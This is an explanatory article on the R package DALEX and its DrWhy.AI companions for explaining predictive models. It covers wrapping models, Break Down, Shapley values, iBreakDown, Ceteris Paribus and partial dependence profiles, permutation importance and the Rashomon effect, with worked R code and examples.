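# DALEX and the DrWhy.AI tools for explaining predictive models

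## What DALEX does and how a model is wrapped

DALEX is an open-source package for the programming language R. It helps people examine predictive models, which estimate an unknown quantity (the price of a flat, a patient's risk of dying) from known variables. Przemysław Biecek, of Warsaw University of Technology, released the first version on CRAN, R's public package archive, in February 2018. Biecek (2018) described the design in *DALEX*, a five-page paper in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. DALEX puts any model behind a common interface so that users can run the same explanation methods on all of them. The manual for version 2.5.3, from May 2026, is by Biecek, Maksymiuk and Baniecki, and its title is the full form of the acronym, *moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation*. DALEX also has a Python version, dalex, and a family of related packages called DrWhy.AI.

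DALEX addresses two problems. The first is that many accurate models are hard to interpret from their parameters. A linear regression has one coefficient per variable, so a reader can take the effect of floor area on price from the fitted equation. A random forest averages the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Boosted trees add up a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. These models often predict better than a regression, but they have thousands or even billions of parameters, and a reader can learn little from any single one.

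The second problem is that R's modelling packages return predictions in different formats. The ranger package, which fits random forests, puts them inside a larger object. R's standard function for logistic regression returns log-odds unless the user asks for probabilities, and other packages produce a table with one column per class. In *DALEX v 1.0 and the Explanatory Model Analysis*, Biecek (2020) recalled reviewing many tools for analysing models while he prepared a conference talk in 2017. The tools were all useful, but each worked differently, and a few months later he began writing something to make them consistent.

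His solution relies on model-agnostic methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. These methods alter the input data in a controlled way, run the model on the altered rows, and base the explanation on how the predictions change. Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, contrast them with model-specific methods, which use the internal structure of one class of model, such as the splits in a forest's trees or the gradients of a neural network.

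They also divide explanations by scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ sharply. Biecek's example in the 2018 paper is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ near the point (0, 0), where changing either variable alone leaves the prediction at zero, although both variables matter across a wider dataset.

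### The explainer object

The function explain() does the wrapping. It takes a trained model and returns an explainer, an object that bundles the model with data, true outcomes and a function for obtaining predictions. (In 2018 Biecek used "explainer" for each explanation method; the current manual reserves the word for the wrapped model.) DALEX comes with an artificial dataset called apartments, which gives the price per square metre, floor area, number of rooms, floor, construction year and district of 1,000 flats. A companion dataset, apartments_test, comes from the same generating model and can serve as held-out data, meaning rows that the model did not see in training. Wrapping a random forest takes a few lines:

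```r
library(DALEX)
library(ranger)

forest <- ranger(m2.price ~ ., data = apartments)

forest_exp <- explain(
  forest,
  data  = apartments_test[, -1],     # every column except the price
  y     = apartments_test$m2.price,
  label = "random forest"
)
```

Only the model argument is required. The data argument holds the rows that later explanations will use, without the target column, which is the quantity the model predicts. The true values of the target go in y. The label is the model's name on charts, which matters when a chart shows more than one model.

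Two further arguments have defaults that work for most common models. The first, predict_function, takes a model and new data and must return one number per row. DALEX has ready-made versions for ranger, gbm, glmnet, caret and several other packages, but sometimes the user has to write one. In Biecek's example, a boosted model predicts the base-10 logarithm of a footballer's market value. DALEX would have explained the logarithm by default, so he supplied a function that raises 10 to the power of the model's output, and he also gave y in euros. Every later chart was therefore in euros. The model predicted a value of about 47.9 million euros for Cristiano Ronaldo.

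The other argument, residual_function, defines the model's error on each row. By default, the error is the true value minus the prediction, but one example in the manual uses the absolute difference instead.

explain() uses these to calculate predictions and residuals for every row, and stores them alongside the model, the data, y, any sampling weights, both functions, the label and a record of which package produced the model. Other DALEX functions can then treat any model, whether a forest or a regression, as a function f: ℝᵖ → ℝ from a row of p variables to a single number. In the extended version of *DALEX* (2018), Biecek assumes only that the user can obtain a prediction for any chosen data point.

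### Mistakes that carry through

By default explain() prints diagnostic messages as it runs, but it cannot catch everything, and a mistake here passes into the charts that follow.

If the user leaves the target, here the price, in the data argument, DALEX treats it as another input. A forest fitted with a formula, as above, ignores the extra column, and charts show the price as a variable with no importance. A model that accepts a bare matrix may fail or read the wrong columns. Functions that search for similar rows can also match flats partly on their price. An earlier release of explain() checked for a duplicated target, but the developers later removed the check, so the user has to check the columns.

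A wrong y is harder to spot. One example in the manual uses an invented dataset to model how long dragons live, but passes their year of birth as the true outcome. The chart that follows is unaffected because it splits a prediction into contributions without using y, but any measure of error from the same explainer would be meaningless.

A classification model with two classes usually returns a column of probabilities for each, and DALEX takes the second column unless the user names another in the argument predict_function_target_column. If an analyst wants to explain the probability of default on a loan but the second column holds the probability of repayment, every contribution will have the wrong sign, because the two probabilities add up to one. An AUC far below 0.5 suggests this mistake. (The AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and random guessing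 scores 0.5.) With three or more classes, naming a column makes DALEX compare that class with all the others together.

Some models return only a class label, but DALEX needs a probability. Labels such as "survived" can't be averaged, and even labels coded as 0 and 1 don't distinguish a probability of 0.51 from one of 0.99. To get probabilities from ranger, the user has to set probability = TRUE when training the forest. The true outcomes have to be coded to match, as zeros and ones if there are two classes, or as a factor (R's type for categories) with the same levels as in training if there are more.

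DALEX's defaults make it easy to use training data by mistake, because if the user omits the data argument, DALEX tries to extract the training data from the model. The manual describes the stored data as the set used for training, but Biecek wrote in the extended 2018 paper that the wrapper should contain validation data. Validation data is better for any method that measures error. A flexible model has partly memorised its training rows, so its errors on them look too small, and a variable that helped it memorise noise can look important. The choice matters less for methods that do not use y.

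### The grid of functions

The main functions got their present names in version 1.0, released in February 2020. Each name combines a prefix for the scope, model_ for a whole model or predict_ for one prediction, with a suffix for the task. Functions ending in "parts" show which variables matter and by how much, those ending in "profile" show how the output changes as a variable changes, and those ending in "diagnostics" show where the errors lie. Code from 2018 uses older names, most of which were introduced in DALEX 0.2.0, according to *DALEX2 0.9*, a changelog from the developers' GitHub organisation, ModelOriented.

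| Task | Whole model | In 2018 | One prediction | In 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | model_performance() | model_performance() | predict() | none |
| Parts | model_parts() | variable_importance() | predict_parts() | prediction_breakdown() |
| Profile | model_profile() | variable_response() | predict_profile() | separate ceterisParibus package |
| Diagnostics | model_diagnostics() | separate auditor package | predict_diagnostics() | none |

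A few older function names still work. The manual lists variable_attribution() alongside predict_parts(), and single_variable() alongside model_profile(). It has no entry for outlier_detection(), another function from 2018.

When a cell of the grid offers several methods, the `type` argument selects one. By default, `predict_parts()` runs Break Down, which splits a prediction into variable contributions by fixing the variables one after another. Setting `type = "shap"` switches to Shapley values, which average a variable's contribution over all possible orders. For a whole model, `model_parts()` measures permutation importance, the rise in error when one variable's values are shuffled. The function `predict_profile()` draws a Ceteris Paribus profile, a curve showing how one prediction changes as one variable changes and the rest stay fixed. The function `model_profile()` averages such curves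 over many observations into a partial dependence profile.

Biecek arranged the tasks as a pyramid, with a single number at the top and more detailed questions below. This order is useful because a result at a lower level can undermine confidence in one higher up. In the football example, according to predict_parts(), Ronaldo's ball control raised his predicted value and his age lowered it, which sounds sensible. Biecek then ran predict_diagnostics(), which finds the observations most similar to the chosen one (50 by default) and compares their residuals with those of the whole dataset. The residuals for players like Ronaldo were spread much more widely, and Biecek concluded that the prediction deserved more suspicion.

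### The DrWhy.AI family and the Python version

DALEX leaves much of the calculation to other packages. Its developers sort the DrWhy.AI family into four classes.

Adapters put models into the common form. DALEX is the lighter package, and DALEXtra covers heavier frameworks. Maksymiuk's *Extension for 'DALEX' Package* lists the Python libraries scikit-learn and keras, and h2o, which runs on Java. ModelOriented has had to update the adapter as modelling tools changed, adding support for tidymodels, a newer R framework, in September 2020.

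Three model-agnostic packages compute the explanations in the grid. The ingredients package computes permutation importance and the profiles, iBreakDown computes contributions to single predictions, and auditor analyzes residuals and overall performance.

Model-specific explainers work only for particular types of model, but they can use the model's internal structure. The randomForestExplainer package shows how deep in a forest's trees each variable tends to appear and which variables interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. EIX provides similar information for XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for boosted trees.

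The fourth class automates the reporting. From an explainer, modelStudio builds an interactive dashboard and modelDown a website that compares models.

Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2020) reimplemented the design from scratch in Python and described the package in *dalex*, which the Journal of Machine Learning Research published in 2021. An Explainer class replaces explain(), and the functions of the grid become its methods, so model_parts(explainer) in R becomes explainer.model_parts() in Python. Each explanation is an object with a table of results and a plot method that accepts several models at once. The Python version also checks fairness by comparing error rates and similar measures across groups of people, and it opens a live dashboard, Arena, for comparing models. Like the R version, it tries to extract missing arguments from the model, but *Do-it-yourself*, a chapter of the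 textbook by Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski, advises readers to supply them anyway "to avoid surprises".

### What the design gains and gives up

The main benefit is that different models become easier to compare. In the extended 2018 paper, Biecek compared a linear model and a random forest on the apartments data. Their mean squared errors were equal, but their residuals differed. The forest made many small errors and a few large ones, and a tenth of its residuals exceeded the linear model's largest. Partial dependence profiles also showed that the forest had learned a nonlinear relation between construction year and price, which the linear model could not represent. Model-specific tools would have made this comparison harder, since regression coefficients and a forest's split counts have no common scale.

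In the introduction to their textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*, Biecek and Burzykowski (2021) give two further reasons. A new type of model may have no dedicated tools yet, and sometimes an analyst can't access a model's parameters, only a remote service that returns predictions.

The developers, Maksymiuk and colleagues, write that model-agnostic explanations "may be less accurate", because they approximate a model's behaviour without using information from its structure. For example, software that uses the structure of a tree ensemble can calculate Shapley values exactly, while general-purpose implementations usually estimate them.

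An approximate explanation may not be good enough for some decisions. In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A small decision tree needs no separate explanation, because anyone can follow the path from the inputs to the answer. Someone denied a loan on the basis of a black-box model gets a simplified explanation of the model and has no way to check it.

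*Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, responds directly to Rudin. It divides work on explanation into two cultures. BLUE work serves the people a model affects, such as patients and bank customers, and concerns trust, legal rights and ethics. RED work serves those who build and audit models and want to find bugs or learn from the data. The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it. Biecek and Samek read Rudin's criticism as applying to BLUE aims, since she objects to explanations that mask or justify the behaviour of models that may not work. They accept that explanations can give lay users unfounded trust, but argue that RED work should accompany every model, especially those that make high-stakes decisions. They also reject the split between interpretable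 models and black boxes, arguing that as few as ten parameters make a model difficult to analyse and that a transparent model can still be wrong or biased.

This is a good defence of debugging, but it doesn't refute Rudin's main recommendation, because finding faults in a complex model doesn't justify deploying it when a simpler one predicts as well. DALEX can help with that choice because it also wraps simple models and can plot both kinds on one chart, showing any loss in performance from using the simpler one. Two other DrWhy.AI packages, rSAFE and xspliner, go further and use a complex model to help train a simpler one. The 2024 position is also narrower than the case for the package in 2018, when Biecek cited legal rights to an explanation and users' trust as well as the detection of bias and poor predictions.

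The interface suits models that turn a fixed set of variables into a numeric score, such as regressions, risk scores, and classifiers that return probabilities. Biecek and Burzykowski argue that this includes many image and text models, but the methods are most informative when each column, unlike a single pixel, means something by itself, as age or floor area does. Biecek and Samek recommend DALEX for tabular data and a different library for computer vision. According to the textbook, the assumption of fixed inputs and a numeric output may fail for models with memory, whose output depends on a sequence of earlier inputs, and for generative models, whose output is text or images rather than a single number that DALEX can explain.

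## Explaining a single prediction

People who question a prediction often want to know why it is higher or lower than usual, or what would have changed it. In DALEX, "usual" means the baseline, the model's average prediction over the reference data. The function predict_parts() deals with the first question and predict_profile() with the second. For the forest wrapped in the apartments example, the calls are:

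```r
flat <- apartments_test[1, ]

predict_parts(forest_exp, flat)                                      # Break Down
predict_parts(forest_exp, flat, type = "break_down_interactions")    # iBreakDown
predict_parts(forest_exp, flat, type = "shap", B = 25)               # Shapley values
predict_profile(forest_exp, flat)                                    # Ceteris Paribus
```

### Break Down

Break Down starts at the baseline. DALEX sets one variable in every row of the data to its value in the observation being explained, then averages the model's predictions for the altered rows. The change in the average is that variable's contribution. DALEX keeps that variable fixed and repeats the step with the next one until all the variables are fixed. By then every row is a copy of the observation, so the average equals the prediction, and the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction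 and the baseline.

In symbols, let m(J) be the average prediction once DALEX has fixed the variables in a set J. With n rows of data,

m(J) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(row i with the variables in J overwritten)

and the contribution of variable j, given the variables already fixed, is

contribution(j | J) = m(J ∪ {j}) − m(J).

Staniak and Biecek (2018) introduced the method in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*. They wrote m(J) as a conditional expectation, which normally means an average over rows that already have the chosen values. Overwriting rows with those values gives the same answer only if the variables are independent. If they are correlated, some of the altered rows may describe flats that could not exist.

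In the 2018 paper, Biecek used Break Down to explain the predicted price per square metre of a small flat in Śródmieście, the centre of Warsaw.

| Variable fixed | Contribution | Total above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| District: Śródmieście | +1042.059 | 1042.059 |
| Surface: 22 m² | +364.385 | 1406.444 |
| Floor: 1 | +279.526 | 1685.970 |
| Rooms: 2 | +279.070 | 1965.040 |
| Construction year: 2005 | −54.566 | 1910.474 |

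The district accounts for more than half of the difference. The last row means that the average fell by about 55 when DALEX set the year to 2005 in rows that already shared the flat's other four features. It does not mean that the model gives a low price to every building from 2005. All the figures depend on the reference data. If the data held only flats in Śródmieście, the district's contribution would be zero, because overwriting it would change nothing.

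For a linear model, each contribution is the variable's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the observation's value and the variable's mean. The order in which variables are considered doesn't affect the contributions in a linear model or in any other additive model, which sums separate effects of single variables.

### Why the order matters

Most complex models are not additive. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, where each variable is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we want to explain the prediction at (1, 1). The baseline is 0.25, since both variables equal 1 a quarter of the time. Setting x₁ to 1 raises the average prediction to 0.5, a contribution of 0.25. Then setting x₂ to 1 raises it to 1, a contribution of 0.5. In the reverse order, x₂ gets 0.25 and x₁ gets 0.5. The two variables play identical roles in the model, but whichever is set second appears twice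 as important.

With real data, the order can even change a contribution's sign. In *iBreakDown*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) trained a random forest on records of Titanic passengers and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 0.964 probability of survival. (*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) is a later version of the same paper.) The table shows the contributions in percentage points.

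| Method | Age | Sex | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down, class before age | +81 | −19 | −6.6 |
| Break Down, age before class | +27 | −19 | +48 |
| SHAP | +41 | −9 | +24 |
| LIME | −16 | +41 | −3 |

(One version of the paper prints −0.66 for class in the first row, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only −0.066 makes the row add up.)

The ship's actual survival rates explain the reversal. In *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a chapter of their textbook, Biecek and Burzykowski report that 20.5% of all males on board survived, but only 13.5% of those in second class, so second class looks like a disadvantage of 7 points. Among boys up to 16, 40.7% survived overall, but 11 of the 12 in second class did, so for a boy it looks like an advantage of 51 points. Both figures are correct, but the first covers males of all ages and the second only boys.

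Break Down therefore needs a rule for choosing the order. Staniak and Biecek used a greedy search that, at each step, fixes the variable that moves the average prediction furthest from the baseline. They also offered a version that works backwards from the prediction, releasing the least influential variable first. The iBreakDown package measures each variable's effect from the baseline once, then fixes the variables from largest effect to smallest. Users can also set their own order, according to the package's CRAN manual, *Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions*. Putting large effects first makes a chart easier to read, but that order is no more correct than another.

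LIME, the last method in the table, generates artificial observations near the one of interest, gives closer ones more weight and fits a simple linear model to the original model's predictions for them. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

All three LIME signs are the opposite of SHAP's. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the disagreements among the methods to interactions, which none of the methods represents. That explains the difference between the two Break Down rows, but it poorly explains why LIME gives +41 points for being male when a fifth of the males on the ship survived. The LIME signs would all make sense, and match SHAP's, if the LIME row described the probability of death.

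### Shapley values and the spread over orders

Shapley values remove the dependence on a single order by averaging over all of them:

Shapley value of j = (1/p!) · Σ contribution(j | variables before j),

where the sum runs over all p! orders of the p variables. In the x₁ · x₂ example each variable gets (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players. Its main appeal is a set of guarantees. The values add up to the gap between prediction and baseline, interchangeable variables get equal values, and a variable that never changes the average gets zero.

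Seven variables already have 5,040 possible orders, so DALEX averages each variable's contributions over a random sample of orders, 25 by default. It also draws a box plot of those contributions, and their spread is often more informative than the average. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, another chapter of the textbook, explains a random forest's prediction that Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class, had a 0.246 probability of survival. First class contributed between 12 and 23 percentage points in every sampled order, with an average of 16. The fare's contribution ranged from −3 to +7 but averaged only 0.2, so an analyst who saw only the average might conclude that the forest ignored the fare.

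Wide boxes are a sign of interactions, not sampling error. In an additive model, a variable's contribution is the same in every order, so its box has no width. For other models, a larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't shrink the spread.

DALEX's box plots come from one fitted model, so they do not show whether the model itself is stable. Even if the boxes are narrow, the forest could have given a different explanation after slightly different training data. To measure this, Gosiewska and Biecek trained 100 more random forests on bootstrap samples, which are random draws of rows with replacement. They ran Break Down for the same passenger with the variables in the same order each time, so any variation came from the models. This check matters when a prediction depends on few cases, as it may for second-class boys on the Titanic.

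### Reporting interactions with iBreakDown

Averaging also hides information. If age and class matter mainly in combination, any division of their joint effect into an age part and a class part is partly arbitrary. iBreakDown looks for such pairs and gives each one a single contribution:

1. It measures the effect of fixing each variable alone, starting from the baseline.
2. It measures the effect of fixing each pair and subtracts the two single effects. What remains is the interaction term, m({i, j}) − m({i}) − m({j}) + m(∅), where m(∅) is the baseline.
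3. It ranks single effects and interaction terms together by absolute size and works down the list, skipping any entry that contains a variable it has already used. It then runs Break Down in the resulting order and fixes both variables of a selected pair at once.

The textbook works through this for Johnny D, an eight-year-old boy in first class with a ticket that cost 72. Being eight has the largest effect, +27.0 points, so age goes first. The interaction between fare and class comes next. First class alone raises the average prediction by 18.5 points and the fare alone by 14.3, but together they raise it by only 9.8, so the interaction term is about −23. This is because 72 is a high fare for the ship as a whole but below the median for first class, so the combination indicates a cheap first-class ticket. The algorithm then skips class and fare as single variables, since they are already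 included as a pair, and takes sex next.

In the final explanation, age contributes +26.9 points and the fare-class pair +3.9. The Shapley values for class and fare, 2.5 and 1.4, add up to the same 3.9 points, but on a chart they make both variables look unimportant, although each has a strong effect and the two effects largely cancel out.

For the two-year-old boy, iBreakDown gives age and class a joint effect of +53.5 points, while their separate effects add up to about 75 points in both Break Down orders. Every explanation must add up to the same prediction, so the difference probably arises because iBreakDown fixes the pair before sex, whereas the Break Down explanations fix sex first. Grouping two variables avoids having to choose an order between them, but the pair must still be ordered relative to the other variables.

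iBreakDown can also miss interactions. A pair enters the explanation only if its interaction term outranks the single effects of both its variables. Johnny D's fare and age have an interaction term of −16.4 points, which never appears because age has already gone first. In the x₁ · x₂ example, the interaction term is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, a tie with both single effects, so even this model is a borderline case. An explanation without pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model is additive. The opposite error is possible too. Biecek and Burzykowski warn that the ranking involves no significance test and becomes more random in small datasets.

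### How often interactions appear

Gosiewska and Biecek tested iBreakDown on 28 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, all with two classes, no missing values and fewer than 100 variables. They trained four models on each dataset: a random forest and three boosted tree models with maximum tree depths of 1, 2 and 3. A tree of depth 1 splits on a single variable, so a sum of such trees is additive. They explained predictions for 50 observations per model and dataset, or 5,600 in total.

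*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* states in its text that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the rows in its tables add up to 36%.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 715 of 1,400 | 51% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 of 1,400 | 46% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 of 1,400 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 of 1,400 | 15% |
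| All | 2,036 of 5,600 | 36% |

The paper does not show how its authors arrived at 71%, and their conclusion that most explanations contained interactions holds only for the random forests, where the majority was slim. The ranking of the models is more convincing, because models that can represent more complex interactions produced more of them. On monks-problems-2, a dataset where allowing interactions clearly improved the predictions, iBreakDown found interactions in none of the additive model's 50 explanations, in 18 of the depth-2 model's, and in all of those for the other two models.

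The 15% for additive models looks like a false-alarm rate, and four datasets account for 192 of the 205 cases. The paper attributes these cases to correlations in the data. That is doubtful, because when the algorithm overwrites columns as described above, an additive function has an interaction term of exactly zero, however correlated the variables are. The scale of the predictions is a more likely cause. Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees as log-odds and then convert the sum to a probability, and this conversion is not additive. Starting from log-odds of 0, an increase of 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but a further increase of 2 raises it only to 0.98. If the benchmark explained probabilities, iBreakDown correctly detected non-additive effects, although the trees contained no interactions. An analyst can check for this by giving explain() a prediction function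 that returns log-odds and running the explanation again.

### Ceteris Paribus profiles

A Ceteris Paribus profile shows how a prediction would change if one variable changed, whereas contributions explain only the prediction as it stands. It plots h(z) = f(the observation with variable j set to z) across the variable's range, with a dot at the actual value. The slope near the dot shows how sensitive the prediction is to small changes, and steps or bends further away show where larger changes would matter. In the extended version of the 2018 paper, Biecek used one flat's profiles to conclude that surface had the largest effect, with lower predictions for larger flats, and that small changes in construction year made no difference.

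For a categorical variable, the profile is a bar chart. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, the textbook's chapter on the method, gives the random forest's predictions for Henry in other classes. His predicted survival probability would fall from 0.246 in first class to 0.054 in second and 0.100 in third, but rise to 0.454 in the deck crew.

The last figure shows the method's main weakness. The profile changes Henry's class to deck crew but leaves his fare at 25, although crew members did not buy tickets. The forest's training data probably include no such person, so its prediction is a poor guide to deck crew. The same problem arises when a profile increases the number of rooms in a very small flat. The ingredients package can add the real observations to a chart, which helps an analyst see how far the data extend, but the chart may not reveal an impossible combination of two ordinary values.

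Profiles can also reveal interactions, because in an additive model the profiles of any two observations for the same variable are parallel. In the model x₁ · x₂, by contrast, the profile of x₁ rises when x₂ is 1 and is flat when x₂ is 0. A flat profile therefore shows only that the variable makes no difference while the others stay at their current values.

Comparing models is useful for a similar reason. Henry's age profiles from a random forest and a logistic regression both slope downwards, but for fare the regression's profile rises slightly and the forest's falls. Whether a more expensive ticket raises or lowers Henry's prediction therefore depends on which model the analyst picks, and neither profile shows what the ticket would actually have done for him. Similarly, a profile for a lung-cancer patient shows how the predicted survival changes when someone edits the treatment column,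 but estimating the effect of actually changing the treatment requires a causal model.

### Choosing a method

It makes sense to start with iBreakDown when explaining why one prediction differs from the average, and to report any pair of interacting variables it finds as a pair. Shapley values are better for comparing many predictions, because iBreakDown may use a different order for each observation, and two contributions with the same label then measure slightly different things. The box plots for Shapley values are worth keeping on the chart, because narrow boxes mean that the simpler Break Down will give almost the same numbers. An analyst who wants to know what would raise or lower a prediction needs a Ceteris Paribus profile, since a large contribution measures distance from the average case, not how much the prediction would respond to a small change.

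A contribution should be checked if its box crosses zero or its sign contradicts what is known about the subject. It is best to rule out simple mistakes first, such as explaining the wrong class. Running Break Down with the variable first in the order, and again with it last, can then reveal an interaction. If the sign changes between the two runs, a report that includes either value should also state which variables came before it.

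## Explaining a whole model and comparing models

Explanations of single flats do not show whether the forest predicts prices well in general, or whether a simpler model would do the same job. The apartments data suit this question because they are deliberately deceptive. Biecek and colleagues write in the DALEX manual that they generated the data to mimic Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets from 1973 that have the same summary statistics but look completely different when plotted. Here the misleading summary is the average squared error that the linear model and the random forest share. The code below wraps the linear model and plots it next to the forest:

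```r
linear <- lm(m2.price ~ ., data = apartments)
linear_exp <- explain(linear, data = apartments_test[, -1],
                      y = apartments_test$m2.price, label = "linear model")

plot(model_performance(forest_exp), model_performance(linear_exp))
plot(model_parts(forest_exp), model_parts(linear_exp))
plot(model_profile(forest_exp, variables = "construction.year"),
     model_profile(linear_exp, variables = "construction.year"))
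```

### Residuals

Two models can have the same mean squared error and make very different mistakes. Suppose one model misses the price of each of ten flats by 300, while another misses nine of them by 200 and the tenth by 735. Both have a mean squared error of about 90,000.

Biecek's comparison showed that the apartments models differ in this way, with the forest making mostly small errors and a few very large ones. The first plot in the code shows the share of flats with an error larger than each given size, so the forest's curve drops quickly and then has a long tail. Which model is better depends on the consequences of mistakes. A website that publishes rough estimates might prefer the forest, while a lender that loses money on a few badly overvalued flats might prefer the linear model.

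The function model_diagnostics() plots residuals against the predictions, the true outcomes or any variable to show where the errors lie. If a model has captured a variable's effect, the residuals show no trend against that variable, so a curve in the plot for construction year would mean that the model has not fully captured its effect. The auditor package has further checks, including ones that find outliers and single observations that strongly influence the fit.

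### Permutation importance

Permutation importance shows how much a model's accuracy depends on each variable. The function model_parts() works as follows:

1. It computes the model's loss, a measure of error, on the data in the explainer. The default is root mean squared error (RMSE) for regression, 1 − AUC for two classes and cross-entropy for more than two.
2. It shuffles the values of one variable among the rows, leaves everything else in place, and computes the loss again.
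3. It repeats the shuffle, ten times by default, because a single shuffle can be unusually harmful or harmless. It then averages the results and moves on to the next variable.

In symbols, with B repetitions,

importance of j = (1/B) · Σ_b L(y, f(X with column j shuffled, round b)) − L(y, f(X)),

where L is the loss, X the data and y the true outcomes. To save time, DALEX uses a random sample of 1,000 rows unless the user asks for more.

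Most permutation importance charts show only the rise in loss, with every bar starting at zero. DALEX starts each bar at the model's original loss and ends it at the loss after shuffling. If shuffling a variable raises one model's loss from 100 to 300 and another's from 400 to 600, the bars are equally long, but their positions show that the second model was much worse to begin with.

For the apartments models, the bars start at almost the same place. District and surface are the most important variables in both models. The largest difference is in construction year, whose importance is almost zero in the linear model and clearly higher in the forest.

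A model can rely on a variable that has low permutation importance. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a boosted model on 20 variables of pure noise. Permutation importance on test data was close to zero for all of them because none helped the model predict, but Shapley values, which do not use the true outcomes, showed that the model's predictions depended on several of them.

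### Partial dependence

Importance has no direction, so it cannot show whether newer flats cost more. A partial dependence profile can. DALEX sets the variable to a value z in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this across the variable's range:

PD_j(z) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(row i with variable j set to z).

A partial-dependence profile and Break Down both set a variable to a fixed value and average the model's predictions, but Break Down does this only at the value observed for the flat being explained. The profile's height at that value is the baseline plus the contribution the variable would get if Break Down fixed it first. By default, model_profile() averages over 100 rows.

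The forest's curved profile for construction year may also explain why the variable is more important in the forest than in the linear model. If prices fall and then rise with construction year, the best straight line can be almost flat, so the variable would add little to a linear model's predictions. The forest's advantage here explains its many small errors but not its large ones, which need to be examined with a residual plot. The comparison also suggests trying a linear model with a curved term for construction year, which would make the forest unnecessary if it performed better than both existing models.

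Averaging profiles can hide interactions. Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which a variable x₂ has a slope of −6 when x₃ is negative and +6 otherwise. The opposite slopes cancel out, so the partial dependence profile is almost flat although x₂ matters for every row. Plotting the individual Ceteris Paribus profiles behind the average, with geom = "profiles", reveals the two groups. DALEX can also average the profiles separately for each level of another variable or for clusters of similar profiles.

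A single profile also does not show how uncertain it is. Repeating the calculation on different rows shows how much the profile depends on the sample. As with Break Down, checking whether the model itself is stable requires refitting it on new samples of the data.

### The Rashomon effect

The apartments models are a small case of the Rashomon effect, in which several models perform equally well but relate the variables to the outcome differently. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives a formal definition of a Rashomon set, as all models f in a class F whose loss is within a chosen margin ε of the best model f*:

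R = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

To make the effect easy to see, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, built a "Rashomon quartet" of four models trained on the same 1,000 artificial observations. They generated the outcome as

y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) + noise.

A third variable, x₃, has no effect on y, but all three variables have pairwise correlations of 0.9. On a separate test set, every model had an R² of 0.729 (the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains) and an RMSE of 0.354. The noise alone has a standard deviation of about 0.333, so there was little left for any model to gain. DALEX's profiles and the fitted models nevertheless differed widely:

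| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (no true effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Straight line, largest effect | Less than a third of x₁'s coefficient | Slightly negative, not significant |
| Decision tree | Steps, flat at both ends | Not used | Not used |
| Random forest | Rising, twice as important as the others | Rising | Rising |
| Neural network | Rising, as important as x₂ | Rising, stronger than in the other models | Changes direction |

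Bootstrap confidence intervals for the profiles barely overlapped, so the differences are unlikely to come from random variation in the data. Checking the profiles against the known formula shows that the linear model comes close to the true 3:1 ratio between x₁ and x₂ but misses the curve. The forest gives x₃ a positive effect that does not exist, because each split considers a random subset of the variables and often uses x₃ in place of x₁. An analyst with real data would have no formula to check against, and the test scores would not help.

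The quartet shows that this can happen, but not how often. Biecek and his co-authors tuned the formula over a few dozen attempts, after which the errors agreed to the second decimal place. They then tried about a thousand random seeds for the training data, but only to match the errors to the third decimal place. Few analysts would choose a model for a difference that small.

### Correlated variables

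The high correlations also helped to produce the quartet. When variables move together, the data contain little evidence about which one matters, so models can divide the effect among them differently. Correlation also causes the main failure of permutation importance and partial dependence, which, like Break Down and Ceteris Paribus profiles, evaluate the model on impossible rows. In the apartments data, where the number of rooms is correlated with surface, shuffling surface alone can produce a six-room flat of 20 m², and DALEX includes the forest's error on that flat in the loss.

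Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, object to methods that shuffle a variable and then reuse the same model. The first version of their paper (2019) traces the problem to how flexible models behave far from their training data. If an outcome depends only on x₁ and a second variable x₂ closely follows x₁, some of a forest's trees will split on x₂ instead. This does no harm on real rows, where the two variables nearly coincide. But in a shuffled row with a high x₁ and a low x₂, those trees predict a low outcome, so x₂ appears to matter. With neural networks, predictions away from the data vary greatly from one trained network to the next, and these fluctuations also inflate importance. A linear model is safer because each variable's importance depends only on its coefficient and its variance.

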